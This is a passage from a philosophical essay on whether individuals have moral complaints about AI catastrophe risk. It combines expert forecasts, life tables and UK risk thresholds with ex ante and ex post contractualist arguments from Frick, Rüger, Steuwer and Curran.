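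AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be a 50 per cent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. When asked when all occupations could be automated, they answered 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts says it does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. In the Cybernews poll, more than half of the researchers thought that AI with general human-level abilities would need a technological breakthrough, and nearly 70 per cent thought that superintelligence would.

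These dates matter a lot to an individual. A woman who is 40 in 2026 will be 52 in 2038 and 56 in 2042, but would be 112 in 2098. A man who is 75 in 2026 has roughly an even chance of being alive in 2038 and about a 30% chance of being alive in 2042.

### From humanity's risk to one person's

A person's exposure adds up the danger year by year:

q = Σ (pₜ × Sₜ × k)

The sum runs over future years t. The probability, as we see it now, that the catastrophe happens in year t is pₜ. Sₜ is the probability that she is still alive in year t, and k is the probability that the catastrophe kills her if she is alive when it happens. If everyone dies, k is 1.

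For lesser catastrophes k can be much smaller. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation would not imply extinction, because people are widely scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further means of killing the survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's question covers the death of anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it. Its experts' estimate of 5 per cent by 2050 therefore implies a personal risk of between 0.5 and 5 per cent, before allowing for the chance that the person dies of something else first.

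Suppose the total probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 5 per cent. That is the 2023 median taken at face value, or the 2024 median with half of it attributed to disempowerment. If the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years, it is half a percentage point a year. In recent American life tables, which show how many people would reach each age if today's death rates lasted, nearly all five-year-olds and about 97 per cent of forty-year-olds live through the decade. Of people aged 75, about 84 per cent reach 80 and 62 per cent reach 85. On average, a 75-year-old lives through a little over eight of the ten years, so his chance of being killed by the catastrophe is about 4.1 per cent.

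If the same 5 per cent is instead spread evenly over the years from 2050 to 2100, the risk is a tenth of a percentage point a year. The forty-year-old has about an 88 per cent chance of reaching 2050, when she will be 64, and could then expect to live about 20 more years. On average she would live through 0.88 × 20 = 17.6 of these years, so her risk is about 1.8 per cent. The five-year-old would live through about 44 of them. The 75-year-old would have to live to 99 to face any of this risk.

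| Age in 2026 | 5% spread over the next ten years | 5% spread over 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 40 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 75 | 4.1% | About 0.01% |

The two forecasts imply the same risk for humanity and nearly the same risk for the child. The 75-year-old's risk is about 400 times higher under the earlier dates than under the later ones, and if the later dates are right he has almost no complaint on his own behalf. The survival figures are American, and a child in a country where many children die young would be somewhat less exposed to a distant catastrophe. If AI speeds up medical progress, people will live longer than the tables imply and be more exposed to late dangers.

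A similar chance of being killed also means a larger loss for a younger person. If the risk comes in the next ten years, the five-year-old loses about three and a half years of life in expectation, the forty-year-old a little under two years, and the 75-year-old about five months. If complaints are measured by expected well-being, as Curran measures them, the child's complaint is therefore several times stronger than the 75-year-old's.

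### When a risk counts as serious

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has set out limits on how much risk of death one party may impose on another. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers in dangerous jobs, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the wider benefit of society. It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

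A 5 per cent risk over ten years is 1 in 200 a year, which is 50 times the public limit and five times the limit for workers. Spread over 2050 to 2100, it would be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the public limit, for those still alive then. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is 5 per cent by 2050 under rapid progress, or roughly 1 in 480 a year. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 4,800, about twice the public limit. Under slow progress, the same death toll would make it about 1 in 24,000, which is within the limit but still some forty times the level that the regulator regards as broadly acceptable.

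As a rule of thumb, a risk of more than one in a thousand over the next ten years is more than British regulators would let an industrial plant impose on its neighbours. These limits govern people who create a risk and could reduce it, so they fit complaints against a company better than complaints against a donor. They also assume that the activity's benefits justify some risk, which defenders of AI would say is true of AI.

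The risk can also be compared with ordinary dangers. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or roughly 1 in 8,500. A forty-year-old American has about a 1 in 400 chance of dying of any cause in the next year, so a yearly AI risk of 1 in 200 would be twice all her other risks of death combined. It would be some 35 times a five-year-old's ordinary risk, which is only about 1 in 7,000 a year. At 75 the ordinary risk is about 1 in 30, and AI would add about a sixth to it. People can therefore reasonably be more alarmed for their children than for themselves.

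A person whose risk is serious by these standards has good reason to complain about whoever creates it. The size of that risk is much less useful for deciding what a donor should do, because a donor can usually remove only a small part of it.

### What a complaint can rest on when forecasters disagree

Hubinger's figure implies a yearly risk of at least 1 in 100, about 240 times the 1 in 24,000 implied by the slow scenario in which a tenth of humanity is killed. On the ex ante view, this disagreement about the risk is also a disagreement about how strong a person's complaint is. Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. He writes that we can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there isn't one here.

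The most workable way to measure the risk behind a person's complaint is to use the probability supported by the evidence available to the person or organisation making the decision. This fits the contractualist idea that we owe people a justification they could not reasonably reject, because an agent can only justify an action by what it was in a position to know. If we used the person's own estimate instead, a man who had just watched a frightening film would have a strong complaint, and someone who had never heard of the danger would have none, however exposed she was. Using the true probability would avoid this problem, but nobody knows it.

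On this answer, what a company's own staff believe matters. If its head of alignment research publicly puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent, the company has to explain why its own expert is wrong before it can rely on the lower figures of superforecasters. A government or donor without inside knowledge has to weigh the different groups. Neither kind of expertise is decisive, and neither group has a record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but only on questions that were settled within a few years. Insiders know what the newest systems can do, though their work may have attracted people who were already worried.

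How the estimates are combined also makes a large difference. Suppose three experts put a person's chance of being killed at 0.5, 5 and 50 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 18.5 per cent. If she thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, her chance of being killed is the mean, because a one-in-three chance of facing a 50 per cent risk already adds nearly 17 per cent. But the highest estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the mean. If that expert lowered it to 20 per cent, the mean would fall to 8.5 per cent and the median would not change. The AI Impacts mean of 18.3 per cent depends in the same way on researchers who gave very high answers, so anyone who uses it should have some reason to believe that those researchers gave the question as much thought as the others.

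Agreement among estimates can also mislead if they share a source. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published polls. People read polls too, so when several insiders name 10 per cent within a few weeks of each other, their answers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

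Shendruk and Khlaaf would say that averaging guesses produces only another guess. They are right that a figure like 10 per cent is not as well founded as a death rate from a life table, and a donor who compares the two should remember that. But a company that goes ahead because nobody can estimate the risk is acting as if the risk were small. To fall within the British limit for the public, the risk would have to be below one in a thousand over ten years. Anyone who thinks a company's project is safe enough to impose on everyone should be prepared to defend a figure that low, and most published estimates are higher.

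Some forecasts may also be low because the forecasters expect governments to act. A commenter on Hanania's article made this point, and it matches the reasoning of the experts who thought early disasters would lead to protective rules. A forecast that assumes such rules is not an argument against them. Someone who complains that a government is leaving AI unregulated can fairly ask how likely catastrophe is if AI stays unregulated, which is how Williams framed his 70 per cent figure.

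## Discounting each person's complaint by her own probability of death

On the ex ante view, a living person's complaint about AI is as strong as the change that a decision makes to her expected well-being. That change is the risk reduction, Δq, multiplied by what she would lose by dying:

strength of complaint = Δq × L

Here L is the well-being she would have had over the rest of her life if AI had not killed her. Years of life are a rough stand-in for L.

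Suppose a government programme would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies. In recent American life tables, a 30-year-old has about 50 years left and an 80-year-old about nine. If the catastrophe would have come at once, the programme gives the 30-year-old an expected gain of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If it would have come ten years from now, the 30-year-old will almost certainly still be alive then, with about 40 years left. The 80-year-old has a little under a four-in-ten chance of reaching 90, and would then have about four years left.

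| Age now | Gain if the catastrophe would have come at once | Gain if it would have come in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 18 days | About 14 days |
| 80 | About 3 days | About half a day |

Her complaint against cancelling the programme is between five and 25 times as strong as his, depending on the date. Someone who thinks that every death gives rise to an equally strong complaint can give L the same value for everybody, and the two complaints will then differ only in Δq.

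Age matters much less than the discount for probability. An 80-year-old who will certainly die without an operation would lose about nine years of life, 180 times the 0.05 years that the 30-year-old would gain from the programme.

### Frick's three vaccines

Much of the case for the ex ante view comes from the philosopher Johann Frick, who tests it on a choice between vaccines in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless a government chooses one of three vaccines and gives it to all of them. The scores in the table come from Rüger's criticism of Frick in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A life in full health scores 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0.

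| Vaccine | What happens | Expected deaths | Each child's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child survives but permanently loses the use of one leg | 0 | 8 |
| Unreliable | Each child has a separate 0.1 per cent chance that it fails and she dies; otherwise she is unharmed | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| Selective | It saves 999,000 children unharmed and is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names are known, because of their genes | 1,000 | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

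The unreliable vaccine gives every child an expected 1.99 points more than the paralysing one, so nobody has an ex ante complaint against choosing it instead. If the choice is between the paralysing and selective vaccines, each of the 1,000 named children would lose 8 points under the selective one, while each of the others would lose only 2 under the paralysing one. The government should therefore choose the paralysing vaccine, even though it paralyses a leg in every child. It should also prefer the unreliable vaccine to the selective one, because the selective one would leave each named child 9.99 points worse off in expectation and each of the others only 0.01 points better off.

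The unreliable and selective vaccines both let about 1,000 children die, but Frick thinks the difference between them matters a great deal. With the selective vaccine we know which children will die, whereas with the unreliable vaccine we know only that some will. He calls the victims of the unreliable vaccine luckless and those of the selective vaccine doomed. Someone who takes the ex post view looks only at the worst-off child in the outcome. Since it is practically certain that a child will die with either vaccine, she would choose the paralysing vaccine over both.

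Frick's main argument against her starts with one child. If Ann were the only patient, a doctor who cared only about Ann's interests would give her the unreliable vaccine. Adding a second child in the same position creates no conflict, because what is good for Ann takes nothing from him, and the same is true with a million children. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell each family that he did what was best for their child, as far as anyone could know. He could not say this to any family if he had chosen the paralysing vaccine. The argument had some success with contractualists, including Scanlon, who later changed his ex post view and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

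### One named man against a thousand strangers

In the choice between the paralysing and the unreliable vaccine, the child who runs the risk also gets the benefit. The ex ante view is harder to accept when one person's safety competes with another's. Suppose two missiles are in the air and we can shoot down only one. The first will kill Peter, who is alone in a field, unless we stop it. The second will kill 1,000 of the billion people who live in large cities, and nobody can tell which ones. Each city dweller has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so Peter's complaint is about a million times as strong as any of theirs. A pairwise comparison of ex ante complaints therefore favours saving Peter and letting 1,000 people die.

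Even if the second missile would kill 100 million of the billion, each city dweller would face a one-in-ten chance of death, and Peter would still have the strongest complaint. But if the missile would kill only 1,000 and someone published a list of the victims, almost any contractualist would save those 1,000 people over Peter, because each of them would face certain death. The list would change the decision without putting anyone in more danger. Adding people to the group at risk has an equally strange effect. If the missile were about to wipe out a town of 1,000, every resident would have a complaint as strong as Peter's. If it would instead kill 1,000 people somewhere in a city of a million, each resident's complaint would be a thousandth as strong, although just as many people would die.

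Frick saw the difficulty in his own example of a trapped miner. We can either rescue the miner, who will otherwise die, or spend the money on safety work that lowers the chance of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 future workers, saving two lives in expectation. Frick would rescue the trapped man, whose complaint is the strongest. With 1,000 future workers, the safety work would save 20 lives in expectation, and Frick grants that his view "goes too far". He would decide such cases by the number of lives lost, which he treats as a moral consideration separate from anyone's complaint. Rüger replies that a supporter of the ex post view could defend her theory in the same way, and that a theory is hard to test if it can be supplemented with a separate consideration whenever it gives a bad answer.

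John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, defends the ex ante view more modestly. He argues that it matches common intuitions in many cases where we must choose between helping the greatest number and helping those most at risk. He doubts that anyone can reconcile it with all our intuitions, but concludes that it identifies something important for an ethics of risk, even if it cannot provide a complete one.

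### Verdicts that depend on what we know

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view gives weight to what we happen to know about particular people. He imagines that the selective vaccine is certain to fail for 1,000 children, as before, but a computer has lost the test results that identified them. Each child now has a 0.1 per cent chance of being among them. On Frick's view this vaccine is as good as the unreliable one and better than the paralysing one, whereas the selective vaccine with the results intact was worse than both. Frick accepts something close to this. He thinks that if a test to identify the doomed children were very expensive, the government could justify going ahead without it, because there are limits to what anyone can expect it to spend on the test.

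In Rüger's other case, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. A bystander must tell him whether to shoot at the ordinary box or the 25 heavy ones, and if she refuses he will kill everyone. Shooting at the ordinary box kills the hostage inside. Shooting at the heavy boxes kills nobody, but the flying glass disfigures the people inside for life and lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see Zeta in the ordinary box, she should choose the heavy boxes, since Zeta would otherwise lose her life and nobody else would lose more than half a point.

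Suppose the glass is opaque, and neither the bystander nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage's expected score is 9.52 if the villain shoots at the heavy boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box. Since shooting at the ordinary box gives every hostage better prospects, the bystander should, on the ex ante view, tell the villain to do so, even though this kills whoever is inside.

Frick can reply that every hostage would have wanted this. Rüger thinks contractualists should be alarmed anyway, because the right choice again depends on the number of people. With fewer than 20 other hostages, the bystander should spare the person in the ordinary box, and with more than 20 she should have that person killed, though each hostage might suffer the same harm in both cases. His objection is strong, because the change from clear glass to opaque only deprives the bystander of information,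 and nobody in the boxes gains or loses anything.

### Steuwer's objective version

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) keeps the ex ante view but changes the probabilities it uses. He distinguishes objective risk, which is a feature of the world, from epistemic risk, which reflects our uncertainty about it. Before a coin toss, the 50 per cent chance of heads is objective. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is settled, and the 50 per cent reflects only our ignorance. Frick uses epistemic probabilities throughout and thinks the distinction makes no moral difference.

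Steuwer argues that it does, using a case called Dust from Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015). A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people in the American Midwest unless the government stops it. One way to stop it would release a hazard over Florida that would cause Bob Johnson, a known resident, to lose a leg. The other would spread a dust cloud over California, where exactly one of 40 million people would die because of a genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is. On Frick's version, each Californian has a complaint about a one-in-40-million risk, which is trivial beside the loss of a leg, so the government should spread the dust cloud over California.

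Steuwer says that this overlooks one existing person, whom the description "the Californian with the predisposition" picks out whatever the government does. If the dust comes, that person is certain to die and so has a full-strength complaint, which outweighs Bob Johnson's. This argument requires a description that picks out a victim whose fate is already fixed. In another of Otsuka's cases, an indeterministic roulette wheel in the sky selects the Californian who will die. Until it spins there is no such person, so each Californian faces a one-in-40-million risk, and Steuwer would spare Bob Johnson's leg.

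Steuwer notes that contractualism is about whether we could justify an act to each person, even if we can't find her or speak to her. He also describes a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. She doesn't know who has which, but she knows that the treatment will favour one at the other's expense. Their interests seem to coincide if she looks only at their prospects, since each has a fifty-fifty chance of having either disease.

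His objective version also gives more weight to the distinction between the doomed and the luckless. Steuwer retells a story, which its original teller could not vouch for, about an air base in the Second World War where crews had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under a rejected plan, half of the planes would have carried extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have had to fly. Each pilot's chance of survival would have risen from a quarter to a half. Steuwer thinks that people recoil from the plan because it sends some men to certain death, and that they would recoil just as much if nobody knew which planes lacked fuel. In his view, drawing lots beforehand doesn't change this, because the later order to fly must also be justifiable to each pilot.

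His version handles Rüger's two cases. The hostage in the ordinary box is already there, so making the glass opaque changes nothing, and losing the test results does not strengthen the case for the selective vaccine. The verdict in the missile case depends on when the victims are selected. If the missile's guidance system already holds 1,000 addresses, 1,000 people are doomed and we should save them, but if it will pick its victims at random on arrival, only Peter is doomed.

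Many readers will find it odd that so much should depend on a guidance system, but Steuwer accepts the parallel result for vaccines. If a vaccine kills one child in a million through a random mutation, we can truthfully say that the child who died had an excellent chance of surviving, but we can't say this if it kills one in a million through an inherited allergy, because the vaccine was certain to kill a child with that allergy.

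A more basic worry is that objective risk may not exist. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, every victim was certain to die from the start. Steuwer replies that we should describe the world at the level at which people act. A person can choose to flip a coin, but not to flip it with a force exact to a hundred-thousandth of a newton, and the act she can choose has a real chance of coming up heads. By this standard, car crashes and elections are matters of chance even if the motion of every particle is determined. Rüger, following Frick, doubts that a moral theory should depend on such chances at all.

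### Is the risk from AI chance or ignorance?

Steuwer does not apply his view to AI, but this paragraph extends it. Suppose a person has a 5 per cent probability of dying in an AI catastrophe. The methods that companies now use may produce systems that will turn against people once they are capable enough. If so, this is already true, just as it was already true which Californian had the fatal gene. Her objective risk from companies building and using these systems is close to 1 if the methods are dangerous and close to 0 if they are safe, and the 5 per cent measures only our uncertainty about which they are.

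Some of the 5 per cent is probably chance. Whether a company rushes to release a system, or a government stops it, depends on human choices, which are open at Steuwer's level of description. A training run that has not begun may also be like a coin toss, since engineers can choose a method but not the exact system it yields. After training, the system's dispositions are a fact that somebody could in principle discover. The two kinds of uncertainty can combine. If there is a 10 per cent probability that the methods are dangerous and, if they are, a 50 per cent chance that people use the systems before finding out, her exposure is 5 per cent, but her objective risk is either 50 per cent or zero.

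In Dust, the government knows that somebody is doomed and lacks only the name, whereas with AI nobody knows whether anyone is doomed. A person who may be doomed by AI therefore may not have a much stronger complaint than someone with a one-in-twenty risk. Two cases in Zameska's *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) help here, though Zameska uses them to defend a claim about the ex post view. In one, a man stands in front of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, and someone has already spun the cylinder. In the other, there is a one-in-six probability that a closed box, which we could destroy, has a person inside. Zameska argues that the man's reasons should take priority, because he certainly exists, whereas there may be nobody in the box to whom we owe anything. People alive today are in the man's position, because each of them exists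 and can demand a justification, but none knows that she is doomed.

The natural way to measure the man's complaint is to take the complaint he would have if he were doomed and weight it by the probability that he is. If that probability is 5 per cent, his complaint is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0, or 5 per cent as strong as a complaint against certain death. Treating him as doomed because he may be would give everyone a full-strength complaint against any project with a one-in-a-billion chance of having already doomed them. Waiting to find out whether he is doomed would not help someone who has to decide now, and Steuwer himself wants contractualism to guide choices on the available evidence. With this weighting, the objective version gives the same answer as Frick's whenever everyone would die together. The two differ when our ignorance hides a conflict between people, as it did with Deborah and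 Eric, and no such conflict over who dies arises when all share one fate.

When a catastrophe would kill only some people, the strength of their complaints can depend on whether we discount by objective probability or by probability given what people know. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone uses AI to make and release a virus that kills the tenth of humanity genetically susceptible to it. No one knows who is susceptible, so given what people know, each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of dying from it. On the objective version, each susceptible person has a complaint about a 5 per cent risk, which is ten times as strong.

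The larger effect is on the projects that compete with AI safety for money. Suppose a government can either lower everyone's exposure from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent or treat all newborns for an inherited disease that kills one in 1,000 of them and that no test can detect. On Frick's version, a newborn has the same complaint either way, about a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. On Steuwer's, the babies who carry the disease are certain to die without treatment, so their complaint is 1,000 times as strong as anyone's complaint about AI. Steuwer's version changes little if the rival project would instead protect people from accidents, which are chancy at the level of human action. His view is therefore somewhat worse for AI safety than Frick's, because it greatly strengthens the complaints behind some competing projects without strengthening the complaint about a catastrophe that kills everyone.

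Even if the systems were certain to be dangerous, the argument would still fail for a small donor. If everyone were known to be doomed without the billion-dollar programme of the earlier example, and it still removed a fiftieth of the danger, a $5,000 gift to it would lower each person's risk by one in 10 million. A patient who needs a $5,000 operation to survive would still have a complaint 10 million times as strong. The donor could appeal to Frick's concession about the mine, where Frick accepted that the number of lives could settle the matter at 20 to one. At an exposure of 5 per cent, her gift saves 40 lives in expectation against the patient's one. Steuwer likewise allows that enough statistical victims could override a doomed person's complaint. But both appeals depend on counting lives, which someone who rejects aggregation hoped to avoid.

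The distinction between chance and ignorance matters more when the complaint is against a company. No investigation can reveal who will die when a risk is pure chance, whereas testing may reveal it when the risk comes from ignorance, so a person can complain that the company did not look. Frick's justification for giving the vaccine without the genetic test depended on the test being very expensive. A company that skips an affordable test of whether its system is dangerous cannot offer that justification, and when the danger extends to everyone alive, it can reasonably be asked to spend a great deal before a test counts as too expensive. If its system was dangerous from the day it finished training, and the company was always going to release it, the people it killed never had a 95 per cent chance of surviving, so the company cannot use that chance as an excuse.

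## Deaths that come all together or not at all

On the ex ante view, a person's complaint about AI is equally strong whether AI would kill them alone or along with everyone else, because only their own chance of dying counts. On the ex post view, it also matters how many people would die in each possible outcome. Two dangers that give everyone the same chance of death, and kill the same number of people on average, can therefore support very different ex post complaints.

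Independent risks, like those of most road accidents, affect people separately, so when millions of people face them, somebody will almost certainly die. A correlated risk kills many people together or nobody. The extreme case is the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, where the number of deaths is either zero or the whole population.

### Wheel and Guns

In Otsuka's case Wheel, the roulette wheel is certain to kill one of 40 million Californians, picked by chance. In a companion case, Guns, the government would instead point a gun at every Californian, and each gun would have a separate one-in-40-million chance of killing the person it is aimed at. In both cases, the alternative is the measure that would cause Bob Johnson to lose a leg.

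Every Californian has the same chance of dying in both cases, so the ex ante view treats the cases alike. According to Steuwer's retelling, Otsuka would let Bob Johnson lose his leg in Wheel. Someone is certain to die in that case, and on the ex post view that person's complaint counts in full, even though chance has not yet determined who it will be.

In Guns the average number of deaths is again one, but there could be none or several. The chance that no gun fires is (1 − 1/40,000,000)^40,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one person dies is 63 per cent. The chance of at least two deaths is 26 per cent, and the chance of at least three is 8 per cent.

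The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau has defended a version of the view that we should anticipate a victim's complaint only when we know that there will be a victim. This would separate Wheel sharply from Guns. Steuwer objects that a trivial change can move a case from one category to the other. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Harm is certain unless the coin could land on its edge and harm nobody. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility makes the toss much easier to justify.

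Steuwer suggests a better procedure for supporters of the ex post view, though he does not hold that view himself. For each possible outcome, we rank everyone from worst off to best off, breaking ties by some arbitrary rule. "The worst-off Californian" then means whoever ranks first, who may be a different person in different outcomes. We discount each rank's complaint by the chance that whoever holds that rank is harmed. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a complaint against a 63 per cent chance of death, the second worst-off a complaint against a 26 per cent chance, and so on.

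### When everyone shares one fate

Steuwer adds a case called Gas, in which the government releases a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing all 40 million Californians.

| | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Californian's own chance of death | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Average number of deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complaint of the worst-off, as a chance of death | 100% | 63% | 1 in 40 million |
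| Complaint of the second worst-off | 0 | 26% | 1 in 40 million |
| Complaint of the third worst-off | 0 | 8% | 1 in 40 million |
| Complaint of the 40 millionth | 0 | Practically 0 | 1 in 40 million |

The last column follows from a general result. Let N be the number of people who die and L what each of them would lose. Then

complaint of the person ranked k = P(N ≥ k) × L,

where P(N ≥ k) is the probability that at least k people die. Suppose a catastrophe has probability q and kills everyone if it happens. The chance that at least one person dies is q, and so is the chance that at least eight billion do, because the same event brings about both. Every ranked complaint is therefore q × L. Each named person also has a probability q of dying, so her ex ante complaint is q × L too, and the two views agree.

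The ex ante and ex post views divide up the same total, the expected number of deaths. People's individual chances of dying add up to this number. So do the chances that each rank contains a victim, because if three people die, three ranks contain one. When people face equal risks, the ex ante view divides the total equally among them, while the ex post view concentrates it at the top of the ranking. The worst-off person's complaint is never weaker than a named person's, and the two are equally strong only when the only possible outcomes are that everyone lives or everyone dies.

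Differences in age do not change the result. If a catastrophe would kill everyone tomorrow, some particular infant has the most to lose and is the worst-off person whenever the catastrophe happens. The complaint is therefore the same whether we assign it to that infant or to "the worst-off person."

The same holds for a reduction in the risk. The earlier billion-dollar programme, which lowers each person's chance of death by one in 1,000, also lowers the chance that each rank has a victim by one in 1,000. So a donor who finds she has almost nothing to say to a dying patient under the ex ante view gains nothing by switching to the ex post view.

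### Curran's verdict on catastrophe prevention

Curran uses this result to argue that research to prevent catastrophes loses on every non-aggregative view. She returns to Arthur's choice between ten dying patients and research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk for 100 million people, and asks what would change if each of the 100 million faced the risk separately.

Without the research, about 100 of the 100 million people would then die, and with it about 50. Curran treats the difference as 50 complaints against death, while noting that strictly there are 100 million complaints, each with its own discount. At least 30 people would almost certainly die with or without the research, so it does almost nothing for the first 30 ranks. The complaint at the 75th rank has nearly full strength, because the research cuts the chance that at least 75 people die from over 99 per cent to under 0.1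 per cent. Close to 30 of the ranked complaints are more than nine-tenths as strong as a complaint against certain death. The others get weaker towards either end of the list, and the strengths of all the complaints add up to 50.

If the risk is correlated, these strong complaints disappear, because either everyone in the country dies or nobody does. The research lowers the chance that everyone dies by five in ten million. This leaves 100 million ranked complaints, each two million times weaker than a patient's.

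| View | Independent risks | Correlated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, full non-aggregation | Save the patients | Save the patients |
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | Save the patients, if tiny risks are irrelevant | Save the patients, if tiny risks are irrelevant |
| Ex post, full non-aggregation | Nearly a tie | Save the patients |
| Ex post, limited aggregation | Fund the research | Save the patients, if heavily discounted complaints are irrelevant |

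The last row needs the most argument, because limited aggregation lets us add up any relevant complaints. Curran thinks the complaints in this row are not relevant, based on what Arthur could say to the ten patients. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that saving them would have left about fifty other people to die. With a correlated risk he cannot say this, since he is almost certain that nobody would have died. He also cannot point to anyone he expects to suffer the combined harm he is counting against them. Her point that nobody may let someone else die to spare herself so small a risk applies here too.

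She allows such complaints to be added up only if we reasonably expect our action to prevent a comparable harm. This condition is hard to meet even for people who think AI is very dangerous. A government that eliminated a 5 per cent risk of extinction would probably save nobody, because there is a 95 per cent chance that extinction would not have happened anyway. If "reasonably expect" means "think more likely than not", no measure against a 5 per cent risk could meet the condition, however many lives it saved on average.

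A reader once asked her why the ex post view should involve probabilities at all. Either 100 million people die or none do, so we could say that a person has an ex post complaint only if something bad happens to her. She answered that we have to decide before we know the outcome, but we can ask how we would justify ourselves in each possible outcome. She also explained why we need to discount. Suppose that curing someone's terrible migraine creates a one-in-100-billion chance that a bystander dies. Without discounting, we would weigh the migraine against a death and leave it untreated. In her paper, she makes the same point about a new flight path that creates a small risk of a plane crashing on an island and killing a resident.

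### Partial catastrophes

The two views agree only when everyone dies. If an event with probability q instead kills a random tenth of the population, each person's own chance of death is q/10, which is the size of her ex ante complaint. On the ex post view, victims fill the first tenth of the ranks whenever the event happens, so each of those ranks has a complaint of q and the others have none. The strongest complaint is therefore ten times as strong as on the ex ante view. The table assumes that q is 5 per cent and the population is eight billion.

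| Who would die | Each person's ex ante risk | Strongest ranked complaint | Number of ranks with that complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5% | 5% | 8 billion |
| A random half | 2.5% | 5% | 4 billion |
| A random tenth | 0.5% | 5% | 800 million |
| One person at random | 1 in 160 billion | 5% | 1 |

This makes some forecasts easier to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast for rapid progress gave a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so a person's own risk could be anywhere between 0.5 and 5 per cent. On the ex post view, the strongest complaints are discounted to close to 5 per cent of their full strength whatever the death toll, and at least 800 million people have them.

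Real forecasts cover a mixture of outcomes. If there is a 4 per cent chance that AI kills a random tenth of humanity and a 1 per cent chance that it kills everyone, with no chance of both, then each person's own risk is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 per cent. The complaints at the first 800 million ranks are about a 5 per cent risk, and those at the remaining ranks are about a 1 per cent risk.

A late catastrophe would also kill only some of the people alive today, because others will already have died of something else. In the earlier example of a 5 per cent risk spread over 2050 to 2100, the 75-year-old had almost no complaint of his own. But the catastrophe would kill many of today's children whenever it came, so the highest-ranked complaints are close to the full 5 per cent.

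The ex post view strengthens complaints about partial AI catastrophes, but it strengthens complaints about small accidents far more. Partial catastrophes may therefore not give people worried about AI a reason to prefer it. Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two measures. The first would prevent an accident that is certain to kill one person somewhere in the world, though nobody can tell whom. The second would lower the chance that AI kills everyone from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. On the ex post view, one person has a complaint against certain death and nobody has a complaint about more than a one-in-100 risk. A pairwise comparison therefore favours preventing the accident, even though the second measure would save 80 million lives on average.

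The ex ante view gives the opposite answer. Each person has a one-in-eight-billion chance of being the accident's victim, and the AI measure lowers her risk by one in 100, which is 80 million times as much. Non-aggregationists who want to prevent extinction therefore have a stronger case on the ex ante view when the competing project saves scattered, unidentifiable people. When it saves an identified patient from certain death, their case is equally strong on either view.

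### Should it matter that deaths come together?

Many people would say that it should not matter whether deaths come all together or not at all. Wheel, Guns and Gas each kill one person on average, so it seems natural to treat them alike. Steuwer calls this idea Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. A death is just as bad for the person who dies whether nobody else dies or a million people do, so it is hard to see why the first death in an outcome should count for more than the second.

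Victor Tadros, a philosopher of law, compares two options. One is certain to kill exactly one person. The other has a 25 per cent chance of killing nobody, a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a 25 per cent chance of killing two. Tadros prefers the second because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid an action that is certain to kill. He also argues that two deaths are not twice as hard to justify as one, because nobody suffers both. Steuwer thinks that respect for separate people supports the opposite conclusion. If we consider each victim's loss by itself, we have no reason to give it less weight when somebody else has died too.

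Yet a supporter of the ex post view cannot easily treat Gas like Wheel. If she discounts each rank's complaint by its chance of harm, every complaint in Gas is trivial, and Bob Johnson's complaint about his leg outweighs each of them. To treat the two cases alike, she would have to add the trivial complaints together, which she refuses to do for the football viewers. But if she lets the government release the gas, she accepts the loss of one life on average to save one man's leg. Supporters of the ex post view often accuse the ex ante view of neglecting people whom nobody can identify, but Steuwer points out that they do the same in Gas.

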